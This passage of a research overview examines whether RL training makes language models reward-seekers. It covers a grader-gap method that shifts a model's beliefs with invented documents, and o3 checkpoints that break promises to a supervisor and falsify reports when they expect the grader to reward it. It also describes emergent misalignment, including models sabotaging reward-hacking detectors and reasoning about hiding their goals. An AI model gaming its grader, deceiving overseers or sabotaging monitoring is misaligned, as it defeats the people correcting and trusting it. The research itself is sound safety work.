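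Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends this idea to a family of motivations that are "maximally fit", meaning that training selects the resulting behaviour as strongly as possible. Reward-seeking is one, and a desire to be deployed might be another if developers deploy whichever model scores best. Redwood Research argues that reward-seeking has no special advantage within this family, and that it is far from certain that any of these motivations will arise. An agent that wants to do its task well may be almost as fit, especially if the reward is accurate.

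A writer replying to the post *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* takes a position between these views. The writer doubts that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, would short-circuit its own reward if it could, and thinks it "wants" to solve tasks only in certain coding contexts. On this view, the evidence counts against pure reward optimisers, but RL could still turn more capable models into partial fitness-seekers.

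### Why varied training may favour general strategies

A simple model shows how selection of this kind works. Suppose a trait, such as looking for the grading script, appears in a share $q$ of an agent's runs. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the weight of each kind of run by $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is its reward and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. If $\eta$ is small, the share changes in each round by about

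$$\Delta q\approx\eta\,q(1-q)\big(\bar R_{\text{with}}-\bar R_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the last two terms are the average rewards of runs with and without the trait. If runs with the trait succeed 60% of the time and other runs 50%, the change is about $0.001\eta$ when the trait appears in 1% of runs and $0.025\eta$ when it appears in half of them. A rare trait therefore spreads slowly at first, even if it is useful. A trait can also spread without contributing to the reward, as long as it tends to appear in the same runs as something that does.

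Now suppose that an agent trains for 100 rounds, divided equally among several environments. In each environment it can use a local strategy that works only there, or a general one that works everywhere, such as finding out what the grader rewards. At the start it is 99 times as likely to use the local strategy. Each round adds 0.1 to the log-weight of every strategy that works in that round's environment. Leaving out strategies that fail, the result is:

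| Number of environments | Gain in log-weight for each local strategy | Gain for the general strategy | Final share of runs using the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 60% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 97% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 99% |

The general strategy wins because every environment strengthens it. Even if it earned only half as much reward as the local strategies, its share would rise to 36% with ten environments. This assumes that strengthening the strategy in one environment also strengthens it in the others. Otherwise, its share would stay at 1% however varied the training was. The same condition appears in a comment on the post *Physics of RL*, which formalises a similar argument. The comment also credits the post with the idea that some motivations improve faster than others. An agent that reasons explicitly about reward may start out bad at obtaining it, but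 what it learns in one environment may help it in the next.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several RL pipelines. The researchers want these measurements to provide a shared basis for comparing and testing the qualitative arguments that dominate this debate, and to help developers address the cause of a misaligned trait.

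Varied training is a remedy for goal misgeneralisation, but it may also favour general strategies, including reward-seeking. It teaches a CoinRun agent not to rely on the right-hand end of the level, for example. Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, and training can separate it from reward-seeking only where the grader and the user disagree, which is where reward-seeking scores higher. Suppose they disagree in 2% of runs, and that in those runs reward-seeking earns 1 and doing what the user wants earns 0. In the simple model with $\eta=0.1$, 1,000 rounds multiply the odds in favour of reward-seeking by about seven, so a small flaw in the grader can have a large effect over a long training run.

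### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Testing whether a real model is reward-seeking requires a condition like the last column of the CoinRun table, where the agent learns that the grader rewards something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test, developed at Apollo Research and OpenAI. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. "Belief" is shorthand for a claim that the model acts on as if it were true. The definition applies whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

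Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward by learning a habit of skipping difficult software tests, without representing the grader at all. And a reward-seeker can behave very well if it expects the grader to reward that.

Models sometimes reveal reward-seeking in their written reasoning. In one example, a user asked an o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But models don't always reveal reward-seeking this way. On tests that targeted it, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without open reasoning about the grader.

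Stating the grader's preference in the prompt does not work well, because a model may treat the statement as a test. One model reasoned that it should follow the user's preference because graders would reward it for doing so.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents:

1. They describe a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite.
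2. A language model expands each authority's part of this description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers.
3. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, using ordinary log-loss. They fine-tune a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and count how often each uses the style in question.

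The documents describe what the authorities prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model cannot imitate the behaviour. The styles are also deliberately unimportant, such as using single or double quotation marks.

The result is a measure that the researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the *grader gap*:

$$\text{grader gap}=\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

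The first term is how often the model uses style $f$ when it has learned that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers the opposite. The second is how often it uses $f$ when these preferences are reversed. If 70% of the first copy's programs and 20% of the second copy's use style $f$, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap.

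The second authority is necessary because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored a certain style. It adopted that style because it concluded that the leadership would endorse the law. If the documents included only one authority, an ordinary helpful model could look like a reward-seeker because it assumed that users wanted whatever the grader rewarded.

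### Checking the method on models with known aims

The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please users, one to please a grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. With the grader-pleasing model, for instance, the gap between grader and user was 81 points on one style. Results for the user-pleasing model were less clear, and it slightly favoured the grader over users on three other sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and Højmark and colleagues think their training had not fully overcome this.

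A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by RL until they passed programming tasks by editing the tests. On one coding style, the average grader gap was 86 points for the gpt-oss-120b reward hacker and 33 for the original model. For a reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, against 2 for the original. Redwood also had the impression that the Kimi model had learned the hacking less strongly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general than how to edit tests.

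### The grader gap over an o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from an RL run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of four authorities, three coding styles and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

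The increase was large on short programming tasks and on a test of broken promises, but smaller and sometimes absent on two other main sets of tasks. An alternative explanation is that later checkpoints were better at recalling the documents. If the model already leaned towards the grader, better recall could widen that gap while leaving the others near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounted for the change.

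Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. The new documents described situations in which some restriction prevents an agent from finishing its task. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants the agent to admit failure honestly. The other version reverses the two preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then do a coding task that required it. This is how often the model broke its promise:

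| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint sided with the grader in both cases, even when this meant being honest against the leadership's supposed wishes. It already broke promises at about the same high rate before reading the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do this. Documents describing a grader that rewards honesty did make it honest. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model values honesty, although its behaviour depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

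The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. Both tests resemble the situations in the documents, which probably made the documents easier for the model to recall. The results come from checkpoints of this RL run, so they do not show how the released o3 would behave after safety training.

Evidence from a model's internals supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This method avoids the main weakness of the grader gap, which is that fine-tuning on invented documents may change a model in unintended ways.

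### An attempt that did not find the effect

The o3 result comes from a single training run that outsiders cannot examine. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect.

This is evidence that RL does not always increase reward-seeking, but the difference has several possible explanations. Olmo 3's training differed from the o3 run, and its RL stage came after SFT and preference training with DPO. The experiment may also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean the setup was poor. This makes their method hard to refute, and more useful for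 comparing checkpoints of one model than for ruling out reward-seeking in a model.

RL does seem to affect a related behaviour in Olmo, which is how often the model says it may be in a test. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* finds that this almost never happened during pretraining. SFT made it more common, DPO nearly eliminated it and RL increased it again. The rate roughly doubled between two 32-billion-parameter versions that differed only in about three more weeks of RL. This does not contradict vigji's result, because a model can recognise a test without trying to please the grader. But it shows that RL on verifiable tasks can make a model more attentive to how people are assessing it.

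### Misbehaviour that spreads beyond the training task

If training strengthens general patterns, rewarding one kind of bad behaviour might produce others. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in invented documents or in the prompt, then trained it by RL in real Anthropic coding environments that allowed such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing those tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about hiding its goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

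This broader effect is called *emergent misalignment*. After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

Other researchers have partly reproduced these results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports misalignment in open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo. The most extreme examples came from models that learned about the cheats from the prompt, but some models that learned about them from documents misbehaved more often overall. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, links to an RL-only experiment whose title reports reward hacking without egregious misalignment. Reward hacking can therefore lead to broader misbehaviour, but does not always. In the experiments that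 found the effect, the models were told about the cheats beforehand, which may have influenced how they generalised from them.

Supervised fine-tuning can also produce this effect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used log-loss to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It did this about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did.

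In a control experiment that helps to explain why, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and training on the same code did not produce the broader misbehaviour. The assistant's actions were the same, but they no longer implied that it was willing to harm its users. How training generalises seems to depend on the motive that best fits the behaviour in its context, whether the training signal is log-loss or a reward.

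In supervised training, somebody has to put the bad behaviour in the examples, where a developer could in principle find and remove it, whereas an RL agent can discover it during training. Good behaviour can also spread through RL. Training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations improved models' results on most of a large set of separate alignment tests.

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit the damage by changing the context in which a model learns to cheat. During training, the prompt tells the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable in this task. The model may still learn to cheat, but it is then following instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the spread to other kinds of misbehaviour.

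Puria warns that nobody can yet predict whether such a prompt will change the motive as intended. Training might strengthen reward-seeking anyway and tie it to other features of the environments where developers use the prompt. The model would then look well behaved in tests that lack those features. Højmark and colleagues also cite 2026 work showing that inoculation prompting can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

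Another proposal is to remove information about training from what a model learns, so that it is less able to work out what a grader will reward. Puria supports removing details of specific training environments and tests, but is wary of removing general knowledge about graders. Models that pursue scores currently tend to satisfy automated graders' criteria literally, but try somewhat harder to work out what people intend. If a model could no longer tell automated grading from human judgement, it might start taking people's requests just as literally. Puria does not consider this the most likely outcome, and no experiment has yet tested it.
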